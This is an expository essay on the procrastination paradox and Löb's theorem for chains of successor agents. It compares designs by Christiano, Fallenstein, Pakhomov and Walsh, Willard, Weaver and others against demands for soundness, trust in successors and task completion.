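The contrast depends on pressing using no resources. Suppose instead that a press uses some, but fewer at later steps, perhaps because the agents' tools improve. Let all the agents value a press at step t at 1 − 0.1/(t + 1). Pressing is then worth 0.9 at step 0, 0.95 at step 1 and 0.99 at step 9, and never pressing is worth 0. Pressing now is no longer the best act and, as with the ever-better wine, no later step is best either, because waiting one more step always makes the press worth more.

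If an agent waits only after proving that a later agent will press, and its theory is sound, then a later agent does press. But an agent that waits because a later press is *possible* and would be better can wait forever without believing anything false. Caution is the better choice here, since agents that share plain PA press at step 0 and miss out on at most 0.1, while agents that never press lose everything.

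A fixed penalty for pressing can also cause trouble if each agent counts only its own penalty. A single long-lived agent that loses 0.1 whenever it presses has no reason to delay, but in a line of separate agents, each would rather leave the pressing to a later one. Like the wine's owner, these agents can't all predict the later choices correctly.

With a different goal, the costly button poses the same problem as Satan's apple. Suppose the button has to be pressed infinitely often, as a machine might need servicing again and again. Meeting this goal is worth 1, and a press by agent n costs 0.1/2^n, which all the agents count equally. If every agent presses, the total cost is 0.2 and the result is worth 0.8. But no single press affects whether there are infinitely many, so each agent improves the result slightly by waiting, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, the result is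 worth 0, even though they share values, have only true beliefs and foresee one another's choices perfectly. The first agent could prevent this by building a line of machines that press without deliberating.

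## Must every way round Löb's theorem give up soundness, trust or completion?

A participant in the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* observed that one can build agents that press the button, but they lack a desirable kind of trust in their successors. Combined with the false theories in the trusting chains, this suggests a trilemma. The suspicion is that no system of agents can meet all of these demands:

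- *Truth.* Every agent's theory is sound. For an agent that uses probabilities, everything it is certain of is true.
- *Trust.* The line of agents is endless, and every agent believes the whole soundness schema (or its probabilistic counterpart) for a successor of at least some fixed mathematical strength.
- *Completion.* The agents reach their liveness goals, including goals that the first agent can reach only by leaving the work to a successor.

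Without its last clause, the demand for completion would be too easy to meet. Agents that share plain PA get the button pressed, but only because each would press it immediately. They would not get it pressed if only a successor with a longer arm could reach it.

### The cases side by side

The table assumes that the standard theories, such as PA and ZFC, are sound.

| System | Only true beliefs? | What an agent trusts in its successor | The button | What the system gives up |
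|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that share PA | Yes | Nothing | First agent presses | Trust |
| Ladder of theories above ZFC | Yes | Full soundness | Pressed after a known delay | The endless line |
| One self-trusting theory | No, inconsistent | Full soundness | Never pressed | Truth and completion |
| Herreshoff's chain | No | Full soundness | Never pressed | Truth and completion |
| Pakhomov and Walsh's chain, with limited proof searches | No | Sigma-1 soundness | Pressed, at no predictable time | Full trust and some truth |
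| Christiano and Fallenstein's chain | Yes | Consistency, so Pi-1 soundness | First agent presses | Leaving open-ended goals to a successor |
| Fallenstein's theory with κ | Yes | Theorems, with κ lowered by one | First agent presses | Leaving open-ended goals to a successor |
| Christiano's probabilistic logic | No | Certainties about particular actions | Never pressed | Truth and completion |
| Reflective oracle | Yes, about programs that halt | The oracle's predictions | Pressed or not, depending on the oracle | A guarantee of completion |
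| Logical inductor after long training | No, only approximately right | Its own later prices | Never pressed | Truth and completion |

A designer can't freely choose which two of soundness, trust and completion to keep. If an agent waits only when a sound theory proves that a later agent will press the button, then a later agent does press it, so no proof-based design can keep soundness and full trust and give up only completion. Agents with endless full trust lose both soundness and completion. If the designer limits trust enough to keep the theories sound, the button gets pressed, but the agents can no longer hand on an open-ended job.

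Pakhomov and Walsh's chain comes closest to an exception. Its agents could leave the job even to a successor with a longer arm, and the only errors in their theories are unrelated to the button. The trilemma therefore depends on two strict requirements, that everything an agent believes is true and that the agent trusts everything a successor might prove. An engineer who cared only about the job might reasonably accept weaker requirements.

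### What is a theorem and what is a pattern

Soundness and full trust provably conflict in any arithmetically definable infinite sequence of classical theories containing PA. If each theory proves the soundness schema for the next, none of them is sound. If the sequence is computable, the same conclusion follows even when each theory proves the next one's soundness only for Sigma-2 sentences.

There is no comparable theorem about probabilities. The logic, the oracles and the inductors are individual examples, and the known impossibility results exclude only particular combinations of properties. For instance, no N-additive assignment satisfies Christiano's reflection principle. Taylor's theorem shows that a coherent system satisfying the principle must be certain that a true description of itself is false.

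A short argument based on Yablo's list goes a little further. Suppose all the agents share one N-additive assignment that gives probability 1 to whatever each particular agent actually does. It then gives a later press probability 1 if there will be one and 0 if there won't. If each agent waits when this probability is at least 98 percent and presses otherwise, it will press exactly when no later agent does, and no pattern of pressing and waiting fits that rule. But the argument doesn't apply to agents that can't predict their successors, because they aren't certain what each one will do. Such agents might still meet all three demands.

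The existing positive results don't settle the matter either. Demski and colleagues prove that certain agents have no incentive to modify themselves, but the result doesn't require the agents' beliefs to be true. They also doubt that a desirable property can usually persist on its own, because the argument that it persists relies on other properties that must persist too. A theorem about agents that trust their successors and finish their tasks would therefore have to show that whatever makes them finish also carries over from each agent to its successor.

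Avoiding Löb's theorem solves only part of the problem. The theorem's proof uses three rules about belief: an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes whatever its logic proves, and, when it believes something, believes that it believes it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. It offers two replacements that avoid this inconsistency. But Christiano's logic also escapes Löb's theorem, because it lacks the third rule, and its agents still never press the button.

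### Lines that end and lists that no program can print

The simplest way round Löb's theorem is to use a line of successors that is known to end. The agents' theories can then be sound and an agent presses the button, but the last agent has no successor it can trust.

In principle, some lists that arithmetic can't describe meet the demands for both truth and trust, and their agents would never wait in vain. But to use such a list, each agent would have to run a program to choose its successor's place in the underlying ordering. No program can follow an endless descent in that ordering, so any line of agents built this way stops after some unknown, finite number of steps. In practice, these lists also give up endless trust.

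Łełyk and Walsh point out that any formal statement of a theory's soundness depends on how one presents the theory. Their chains for Sigma-2 soundness and above exploit this. Trust is again weakened, since a parent may be unable to match the description it trusts to its successor's source code.

### Arithmetic without multiplication

Gödel's theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic, so another approach is to use a theory with less. One can add to any theory the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from this theory together with this sentence", but the result is usually inconsistent. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard 2001) constructs theories that remain consistent with such an axiom. They use subtraction and division in place of addition and multiplication. These operations never produce a number larger than the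 ones they start from, so the theories need not assume that any two numbers have a product. They can still prove all of PA's Pi-1 theorems, restated in terms of subtraction and division.

Willard's theories come in two main kinds:

- Some assume neither that any two numbers have a product nor that they have a sum. They can prove that no ordinary proof from their axioms leads to a contradiction.
- Others keep addition. They can prove this only for proofs in a restricted format that doesn't allow intermediate lemmas, and such proofs can be enormously longer than ordinary ones.

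Two results leave little room for improvement. Pavel Pudlák proved that no consistent theory in which addition and multiplication always have a result can prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs. Robert Solovay extended this to theories that assume only that every number has a successor, provided they also prove PA's Pi-1 theorems about subtraction and division.

Willard proves a version of Löb's theorem that rules out full self-trust even here, since no consistent theory of this kind can have the soundness schema for all its Pi-1 sentences. The theories have a weaker principle instead. If the theory proves that every number has a property, it may infer that every number up to x has it, as long as x is not among the very largest numbers. In one version, x meets this condition if some number exceeds it by at least two. So a parent that learns its successor has proved that the world will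 always be safe can conclude that the world will be safe until any particular date, much as in Fallenstein's design with κ.

For Sigma-1 sentences the restriction makes no difference, so the theory can infer "some number has the property" from the fact that it proves this sentence. The reverse holds in Christiano and Fallenstein's chain, where a parent can accept a promise of safety but not a promise to finish. Willard's theories can't infer safety from consistency as that chain's agents do, because they would then have the schema that the theorem rules out.

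An agent of this kind could thus trust an equal to get something done and remain sound, but its trust about safety would be limited. The version without addition can't prove that every time step has a next one, and the version with addition lets the agent trust only proofs without lemmas. Both also lack the mathematical strength that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted every successor to keep. Willard calls the systems "clearly awkward in some serious respects".

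### Assertible instead of true

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) keeps PA and changes what the agent believes about its proofs. The aim is to let a machine act when an assistant reports having proved an action safe, without checking the proof line by line.

One could let the machine act on "A is provable" as it would act on A. This doesn't help if the machine proves only "A is true or A is provable", without proving either one. Deleting every mention of provability from its theorems is worse, because that can turn truths into falsehoods. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from both halves leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false because PA is consistent.

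Weaver instead adds the word *assertible*, which means roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. The theory may infer "A is assertible" from A, but has no general rule for the reverse inference. It also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. A sentence that denies its own assertibility then causes no contradiction. The theory refutes the sentence but can't prove that the sentence is not assertible.

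With these restrictions, the theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves a false arithmetical sentence, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on.

Suppose agents in the button problem wait if they can prove, with any number of "it is assertible that" in front, that a later agent presses. By Weaver's theorem, an agent that waits is right that a later one presses, so the button gets pressed. But each inference about a successor adds another "it is assertible that". An agent that accepts up to seven of these can rely on a successor that accepts up to six, which can rely on one that accepts up to five. If the successor accepts any number, no fixed limit is high enough for the agent relying on it. The system stays sound but weakens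 trust, and leaving the button to a successor again requires a counter that runs down.

### A logic that tolerates contradictions

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. A logic is *paraconsistent* if this isn't so (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paraconsistent Logic*, 1996). A theory with such a logic might contain its own soundness schema, and even some contradictions, without proving every action safe.

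*Paraconsistent tiling agents (very early draft)*, posted in 2015, builds on this idea. It uses a version of PA with the philosopher Graham Priest's *logic of paradox*, in which a sentence can be both true and false. The theory proves its own soundness schema but does not prove everything, so Löb's theorem must fail for it. The author wasn't sure which step of the theorem's proof fails.

One reader asked whether, for at least some simple class of sentences, an agent's proof that an action achieves the goal guarantees that it does. The author's replies give no such guarantee. Another reader pointed out that an agent might prove that an action achieves the goal and take it, even though it could also prove the opposite. They suggested requiring a proof that the action *consistently* achieves the goal, but doubted that a paraconsistent logic could easily express this. The author thought the requirement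 might work and that the agents needed it.

The button problem shows why the missing guarantee matters. Each agent's argument for waiting uses the soundness schema and a simple division into cases, but no contradiction. If the logic permits those steps, every agent proves that someone will press the button later, so nobody presses it. The draft keeps full trust but gives up truth, and it does not rule out losing completion as well.

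### Successors that are no worse than their parents

In game theory, Löb's theorem lets programs that read each other's source code prove that they will cooperate. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, by cousin_it, tries the same approach with successors. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those accept, and so on. X can find out whether PA proves any given sentence.

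If X accepts only programs that PA proves to be winners, it can't accept itself, because of the Löbian obstacle. Suppose that X instead accepts Y when PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, but it also accepts everything else:

1. A winner accepts only winners. So if X accepts Y, then Y is a winner if X is.
2. X accepts Y exactly when PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". So PA proves that if PA proves this sentence, the sentence is true.
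3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the sentence for every Y, including programs that refuse chocolate.

The version that works counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X says yes to chocolate, and accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. This program accepts itself. It can't lose in one step, so if PA is sound, nothing it accepts can lose in one step. X therefore can't lose in two steps, and the same reasoning extends to any number of steps. Löb's theorem no longer applies because step 1 now shows only that if X can't lose within n steps, the programs it accepts can't lose within n − 1.

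*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes the definition of success instead. A program is *good* if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that a fixed theory, such as PA, proves good. A program that takes the chocolate and accepts exactly the successors that PA proves good meets this definition by construction. PA can verify this, so the program accepts itself. People who trust PA can then conclude that all the program's descendants take the chocolate.

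The program still doesn't trust PA, since it rejects a successor that would accept a proof that a proof exists in place of the proof itself. Payor acknowledges that the trick is specific to this problem.

Neither method ensures that the button gets pressed. An endless line of waiting agents never fails at any particular step, so the rule that counts steps would accept every successor. In Payor's approach, an agent would have to count as good if it presses or if PA proves that its successor is good. In a line where nobody presses, if PA proved that all the agents were good, then each agent's successor would be provably good, so all the agents would be good. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they are all good. Both methods therefore keep truth and endless lines of successors, but they weaken trust and give up completion.

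### Whether limited trust is enough

None of these escapes meets all three demands, but a sensible agent may not need all three. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a 2014 post by the pseudonymous Squark, argues this after a failed attempt to get more. Squark's agents use a variant of the theory with κ in which they can ask a device whether κ is larger than a given number. The device always answers yes, although the agents are sure that it will one day answer no. They never lose mathematical strength, but they do procrastinate. Squark tried to correct the false belief by letting κ stand for an infinite ordinal, but withdrew the proof because it requires κ to have an immediate predecessor, which some ordinals lack.

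Squark nevertheless didn't consider procrastination a severe problem, because avoiding it requires only that the value of a plan not drop at infinity, a condition called *semicontinuity*. One example is the goal of outputting m² + 1 at every step m, or else outputting 0 at the first step that departs from this pattern. Any failure shows at some finite step, and Squark's agents are guaranteed to reach every goal of this kind. Goals with deadlines or discounting also satisfy the condition.

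Limited trust can cover some tasks of unknown length. Suppose an agent can prove that an object exists, but not how long finding it will take. The agent can require every successor to do one more step of an exhaustive search each day, and otherwise leave them free to look for a faster method. "Nobody ever skips the daily step" is a safety goal, so agents in Christiano and Fallenstein's chain can trust each other about it. The parent proves for itself that the exhaustive search must end.

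Fallenstein and Soares take the other view, that these restrictions only avoid the difficulty, because no formal system that trusts its successors has yet captured the reasoning people use to get the button problem right. Willard similarly asks how people "muster the physical energy and psychological desire to think" if they can't assume that their own reasoning is consistent. Payor suspects that all the difficulties with Löb's theorem come from formal systems that don't properly account for self-knowledge.

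The procrastination theorem limits what this missing reasoning could be. If a program could list everything a person accepts about arithmetic, and the list were true and included PA, then that person couldn't fully trust an endless, describable line of equals either. Solving the button problem doesn't require such trust. A person looks at the whole line, notices that every agent has the same reason for waiting, and stops relying on the others. Designers can reason the same way in set theory about agents with weaker theories. An agent that fully trusts its successors can't accept the conclusion, because it implies that this trust is misplaced.

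People also limit their trust. Someone who needed a taller assistant to press a button would probably say "press it now" or "press it by Friday". Limited trust therefore seems to be enough whenever the parent can supply a deadline, a counter or a slow method that is sure to work. It is not enough when the parent has no such method and success depends on ideas that only the successor will have. The successor might then prove that its plan will eventually succeed, but a parent that trusts only the successor's consistency could not rely on that proof.
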